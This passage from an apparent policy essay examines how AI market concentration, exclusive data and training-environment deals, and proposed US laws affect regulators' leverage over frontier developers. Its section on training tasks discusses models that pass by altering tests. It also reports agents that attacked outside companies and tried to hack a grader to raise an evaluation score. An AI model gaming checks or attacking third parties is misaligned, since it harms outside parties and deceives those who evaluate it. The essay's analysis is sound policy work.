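Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour is much easier to defend than agreeing to hold back a better model until next year. If existing law allows developers to cooperate on this kind of safety work, they don't need a more concentrated market to do it.

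In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to protect some safety cooperation from antitrust liability. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

### Exclusive training tasks that resist cheating

Well-made RL environments could make models safer, and exclusive contracts would keep that benefit from rivals. Suppose a model has to repair a program, but it can also pass the task by changing the tests. Each time it does so, training rewards it for cheating. If 5% of a developer's 100,000 tasks have such a loophole, its model has 5,000 opportunities to learn to cheat. With better tasks, the share might be 1%, which would leave 1,000 opportunities.

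Cheating on tests can have consequences outside them. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies in 2026 to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei says they also tried to hack the grader. Nobody has shown that better training environments would have prevented this, but a model that has often earned rewards by cheating seems more likely to cheat again.

If one developer bought exclusive use of the most carefully built tasks, its model might become safer while its competitors trained on tasks with more loopholes. This is an inference from how such training works, partly supported by Barber and Denain's interviews, in which developers and suppliers said quality control was harder than finding experts.

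The higher price of exclusive use may also pay for that quality. A startup could then use what it learned to build better tasks for other customers, unless its contract prevented this. A developer could also keep its tasks private but publish the loopholes it found and how to detect them. Rivals would get much of the safety benefit without seeing which skills the developer was training. Rivals would lose more if only a few suppliers could build reliable environments and one developer had booked all their capacity.

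## Effects of a more concentrated market on regulators' leverage

If a developer won't take enough care voluntarily, a regulator may be able to force it to. A regulator has leverage when the developer would lose more by refusing to comply than the state would lose by enforcing the rules. The developer might face a fine, a lost contract or a blocked product. The state has to pay inspectors and lawyers, and it may also lose a service that its own agencies use.

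### Fewer companies to inspect

With fewer developers, a regulator can examine each one more closely. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework under which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release one if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on how many evaluations CAISI could finish on time. If CAISI could complete 20 evaluations a year and each developer released six models, it could fully evaluate all 18 models from three developers but only 20 of the 30 from five.

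Other regulatory work takes about as long for two developers as for five. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists such duties for a new federal office proposed in a bill in Congress, including licensing outside verifiers and defining when a developer has changed a model substantially. The bill's sponsors already wanted to regulate only a "handful of companies", as one sponsor put it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), so having one fewer company to regulate would save little work.

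Concentration can also make it clearer who is responsible for harm. If a hospital's software combines three developers' models and gives a patient dangerous advice, each developer can blame the others. Large developers have more to lose, too. A startup with $4 million in the bank can't pay more than that, so a $100 million fine wouldn't deter it much more than a $4 million fine would.

### Three suppliers or one

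The main counterargument is that a government can't easily punish a company it can't replace. For example, a government department might threaten to end its contract for a developer's model unless the developer admits outside evaluators, but it would struggle to carry out that threat if no other company could supply a suitable model.

| | Three suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit from the contract | 100 | 100 |
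| Developer's cost of admitting evaluators | 60 | 60 |
| Government's cost of ending the contract | 40 | 500 |
| Value to the government of having evaluators | 150 | 150 |

With three suppliers, the government can switch for $40 million, the cost of retraining staff and adapting software. Admitting evaluators is worth $150 million to the government, so switching to a supplier that admits them would leave it $110 million better off, which makes its threat to switch believable. The developer gives in because it would make a $40 million profit by admitting evaluators and none by refusing. With one supplier, ending the contract means doing without the model, at a cost of $500 million. The developer knows the government won't do that for evaluators worth $150 million, so it can safely refuse.

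The government keeps most of its leverage as long as it has two suppliers, because it can still switch unless both reject the same condition. An exclusive data licence that drove out one of five developers would therefore change little. But a licence could weaken the government's position without driving out any developer. If sole rights to a set of engineering records made one model worth $150 million a year more to the department than any other, switching would cost $190 million, and a threat to switch would no longer be believable.

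Fines avoid this problem because the government can keep using the model while it punishes the developer. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). A year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, far more than the cost of the evaluators in the example. But that is less than 2% of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion, and it might pay the fine to protect something more valuable.

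### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. Vipra and Korinek think a concentrated AI market may make capture more common, partly because a dominant company keeps more of the benefit from its lobbying. If a weaker law would save the industry $1 billion a year, each of five equal developers gains $200 million and may leave the lobbying to the others, while a monopolist gains the whole billion.

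Five developers can lobby together through a trade association, but they also contradict each other, which helps legislators. For example, Cohere's chief executive publicly attacked the larger developers' request for an antitrust exemption. A legislator dealing with a monopolist would hear fewer such objections from people who understand the technology.

Competition doesn't stop companies from seeking weak rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

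Large developers may also welcome strict rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. Friedl and Nicholas (2024), in *Regulating Large Language Models*, report that several participants at a 2023 meeting of scholars and digital rights advocates suspected incumbents of this. Secret rules can also favor large developers, because newcomers can't prepare for tests they haven't seen. The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large companies had read it, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview.

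Regulators also rely on expertise that developers pay for. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadline is part of a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). If a client leaves over a harsh audit, an auditor with six equal clients loses a sixth of its income, while an auditor with two loses half. Auditors in a more concentrated market would therefore have more reason to be lenient, unless someone other than the developers chose and paid them.

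### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used its power as a customer to demand that Anthropic place fewer restrictions on Claude. It wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered it removed within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's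 *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The courts have disagreed about whether the government could do this. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, held that it couldn't impose "sweeping penalties" on Anthropic mainly for criticising its views (Fortune, 2026). A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

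The Pentagon could make its threat because it had another supplier, as in the left-hand column of the table. But Anthropic refused, so the threat of losing a contract doesn't always work on a company that cares more about a principle or its reputation than the contract. Replacing Claude also wasn't easy. The removal order allowed about six months, and Lin noted that the Pentagon had continued to pursue work involving Anthropic after calling it a risk.

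If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, the Pentagon might have had to accept its two restrictions. People who support those restrictions could see that as an advantage of concentration, but a monopolist could just as easily have insisted on terms they disliked. According to The Jerusalem Post, the government argued that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during operations. This risk would be more worrying for a department with only one supplier, and harder for it to address.

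### Powers to block a model

In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026). On June 30, after working with the government for about two weeks, the company announced that Fable 5 would return (Fortune, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

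Competition probably strengthened the government's position. During the ban, Anthropic's customers could use other companies' models, so the public was harmed less and Anthropic risked losing those customers permanently. A monopolist's customers would have had to wait, and might have pressed the government to give in.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these actions amount to licensing without Congress's approval. It warns that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor, perhaps a company in which the president's family had invested. Using leverage this way could itself concentrate the market.

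Three proposals in Congress would give the government explicit legal powers, but none had become law by early December 2026. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over releases |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block dangerous ones |
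| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

Blocking a new model usually harms the public less than withdrawing an old one, because hospitals and businesses can keep using the version they have. This makes a single supplier easier to control than the earlier example implies. If going without an upgrade costs the department $30 million instead of $500 million, the government can credibly hold the upgrade back until the developer admits evaluators, whose access is worth $150 million. The MONITOR Act would make the developer wait even if the regulator did nothing, whereas the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would let the developer go ahead if the regulator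 missed a deadline.

A developer could still use an unreleased model internally, perhaps to help build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would therefore also require tests before internal use, and it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. Approval delays could also hurt competition, since a large developer can sell its older models in the meantime and a startup may have nothing else to sell.

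### Chinese models that anyone can download

More suppliers help a regulator only if it has some power over them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China reported that November on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They compared the trend to the spread of Huawei's cheap network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace. Models may be harder to trace than network equipment because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

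Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). An American regulator therefore can't pressure those developers by threatening their income from these companies. It can regulate Airbnb and DoorDash, but they didn't train the models and may not know how they were trained.

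The developers also have limited leverage over Airbnb and DoorDash, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does. DoorDash said replacing one Chinese model could take six months, but that model was part of a larger system. The committees' warning is more convincing about future versions, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements and China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

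The committees found that low prices, customisation and good performance were attracting American companies to Chinese models. If exclusive data licences left only a few expensive American models, more companies would probably switch to Chinese ones. American regulators would then have fewer domestic developers to watch but would control a smaller part of the market.

### What licences reveal about training data

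Licensing training data produces contracts, invoices and delivery records that a regulator can demand. If officials wanted to know whether a model had trained on a laboratory's unpublished virus research, they could check these records much more easily than billions of crawled web pages.

The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template, companies describe the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most material. For licensed data, they state whether they have commercial agreements with rights holders and what types of content the agreements cover. They don't have to give the owners' names or the terms, so the public can't tell from the summary whether a licence is exclusive.

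The Commission can demand more detailed documents about where training data came from. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. Developers might disclose less under American rules, since the July version of the FRONTIER Act let them remove trade secrets from their public reports.

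A regulator has to suspect that an exclusive deal exists before it can ask for the contract. Its best informants are often competitors that a data owner has refused to supply, and it loses them if exclusive licences drive them out of the market.

### Data that governments hold

Governments own data that developers may want, such as health records and the results of publicly funded experiments. They could offer access only to developers that accept safety conditions. Suppose a set of medical records would add $80 million a year to a developer's profits, and the government asks the developer in return to admit evaluators, which would cost it $60 million. The developer gains $20 million by accepting. But if it could commission equally good data for $50 million, it would gain $30 million by refusing. The government's leverage therefore depends on how hard its data are to replace, as a private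 owner's does.

Unlike cancelling a contract, withholding data doesn't deprive the government of a service it already uses. It can influence even a monopolist, but it works better when there are several developers, because one that refuses the government's conditions loses access to data its rivals can use. A developer that has already trained on the records, however, has less reason to keep its promises. To keep its leverage, the government could release new records each year, or keep the records on its own computers and let developers train there. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build a platform of this second kind, for training AI on federal scientific data, as part of the Genesis Mission. The order calls for strict security standards for outside partners.

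The law limits what governments can ask for in return for their data. American copyright doesn't protect works by federal employees, so agencies have little control over material they have already published. In the EU, the directive that bans most exclusive deals over public-sector data also requires any conditions on reuse to be proportionate and non-discriminatory. A safety condition would probably have to apply to every developer that wanted the same data.

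Developers in other countries may ignore all of this. They can copy a licensed archive from the web, or distil a model trained on it, without signing a licence or publishing a summary. Private data are easier to protect because a developer needs someone to supply them. The House committees found that American companies were helping to supply the data that train Chinese models. The US government can restrict what American companies sell to a developer in Beijing, even though it can't inspect that developer's offices. An exclusive licence with an American developer would also keep the data from Chinese buyers, at least until the licence expired.
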